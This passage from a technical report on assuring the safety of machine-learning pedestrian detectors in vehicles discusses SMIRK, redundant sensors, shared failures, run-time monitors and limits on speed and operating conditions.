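Borg and colleagues set much narrower conditions of use for SMIRK, which operates on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing the safety of machine learning, which calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The safety case was large even for this simple use. They warn that nobody should install SMIRK in a real vehicle.

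The detector is YOLOv5s, trained on simulated images. The full dataset covers 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The training and verification images show different figures, and engineers who hadn't developed the detector tested it. To test the whole braking system, Borg and colleagues used 13 scenarios with shapes and 25 with pedestrians. They chose the pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once.

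With at most one pedestrian present, NMS can't delete a neighbour's box, so the case provides no evidence about the couple. It also provides little evidence about the child, because the tests' "occluded" group contains people cut off by the edge of the image, not people behind a van.

The limit on misses in successive images is stricter than the 7% limit. If a detector misses 7% of pedestrians independently in each image, it misses the same person at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%. The detector would need a miss rate of at most about 3% to meet the requirement, or about 1% if it misses the same people in every image.

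The definition of a miss needs more care. Borg and colleagues count a false negative only if an image with a pedestrian has no predicted box. If this is taken literally, a false detection on a bush would stop a missed pedestrian in the same image from being counted. An assessor should count every pedestrian without a matching box, and record separately whether a badly placed box would still have made the car brake.

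### Protecting people the detector misses

Enlarging boxes can't help people who have no box, so *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining the method of Schuster and colleagues with other safeguards, such as a second detection channel or a monitor.

#### A second sensor or detector

A second channel reduces misses only if the vehicle responds when either channel detects someone. Suppose a camera misses 7% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it fails to brake for 0.35% of pedestrians, but if it brakes only when both do, that rises to 11.7%.

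SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object on a collision course and the camera then recognises a pedestrian. Two checks, one for unfamiliar images and one for physically implausible detections, can also prevent braking. These conditions reduce needless braking, which suits driver assistance, but an automated car without an attentive driver needs a different rule.

For aircraft, Fenn and colleagues suggest a self-checking pair, in which two channels use different sensors and detection methods and the system compares their results. A larger version, the dual self-checking pair, has a second pair that takes over when the channels in the first disagree. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) describes this version and its assumption that the two pairs are independent. The design also requires exact agreement within a pair, which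 is unrealistic for boxes because two detectors rarely place them at identical coordinates.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that allows for such differences. Two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, look for airport signs in images from the aircraft's camera. If they report different kinds of sign, or their boxes have an IoU below 0.32, the system marks its output as invalid. Different people developed the two detectors in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

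The IoU limit of 0.32 keeps the output available more than 95% of the time, but it is too loose for pedestrians in a group. Two boxes of equal size still count as agreeing when one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width. At the crossing, one detector might report only the front person in the couple and the other only the neighbour. The boxes would have an IoU of 0.60, and the comparison would accept them as the same person.

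#### Errors that both channels share

If both detectors miss the child, their outputs agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Even if their networks differ, both detectors can also delete the neighbour's box after detection if both use NMS with a threshold of 0.5.

Even a few shared misses can greatly reduce the benefit of a second detector. If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, 1% of pedestrians are missed by both. But suppose 4% of pedestrians are so well hidden that both detectors always miss them. If each detector still misses 10% overall, and its other misses are independent, 4.4% of pedestrians are missed by both.

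*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that it is difficult to make machine-learning components truly different and to estimate how far their differences prevent shared faults. Dmitriev and colleagues took many steps to separate their detectors, but they don't report how often both miss the same sign. That rate matters for their argument because they rely on two different detectors and a monitor to justify 5 of the 23 certification objectives they analysed.

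An assessor can measure the joint miss rate by running both channels on the same pedestrians and counting how many both miss. The test needs many people hidden by vehicles and by each other, since they are the ones both channels are most likely to miss. Using different types of sensor doesn't guarantee independence, because a van may block the view of both a camera and a lidar behind the same windscreen.

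#### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the detector while the vehicle is driving and triggers a safer response if something seems wrong. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* recommends detecting images unlike the training data and checking whether inputs and outputs are plausible.

An unfamiliar image is a poor indicator of a hidden pedestrian. A street with a parked van looks ordinary, but the detector can miss a child hidden by the van. Fenn and colleagues raise a similar problem with inputs that resemble the training data but that the network still gets wrong. They also note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained networks and so need their own safety evidence.

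In aviation, a monitor can reduce the level of assurance required of the function it checks, but only if it detects every relevant failure under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is possible for machine learning. A car's safety argument should therefore credit the monitor only with the share of misses it catches in tests.

A monitor can also cause misses. SMIRK compares each image with a version that a small network has compressed and rebuilt, and treats a large difference as a sign of something unfamiliar. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later images. This policy assumes that each scene contains only one object. On a real road, one false alarm could make the car ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK also switches the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, because the check is highly unreliable at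 that range.

#### Limits on use and speed

Developers can restrict the conditions in which the detector operates. Fraunhofer's example limits for pedestrian detection include a height of 50 to 250 centimetres, a distance of 3 to 50 metres and less than 50% of the person hidden. Developers can program the car not to drive in fog or on a motorway, but they can't prevent a person who is 75% hidden from walking beside someone else. If the safety argument excludes such people from the detector's task, another part of the vehicle has to protect them.

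Lower speed can protect the child even if no detector finds the child in advance. The car only needs to recognise that the van blocks its view. If it reacts 0.4 seconds after the child comes into view and then brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in time from about 29 km/h when the child appears 10 metres ahead, but only from about 19 km/h when the child appears 5 metres ahead.

These speeds depend on the detector finding the child promptly once enough of the body is visible. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on the detection delay, measured in tests where people step out from behind vehicles. If the first box comes half a second later than assumed, a car travelling at 29 km/h covers another 4 metres before it starts to brake.
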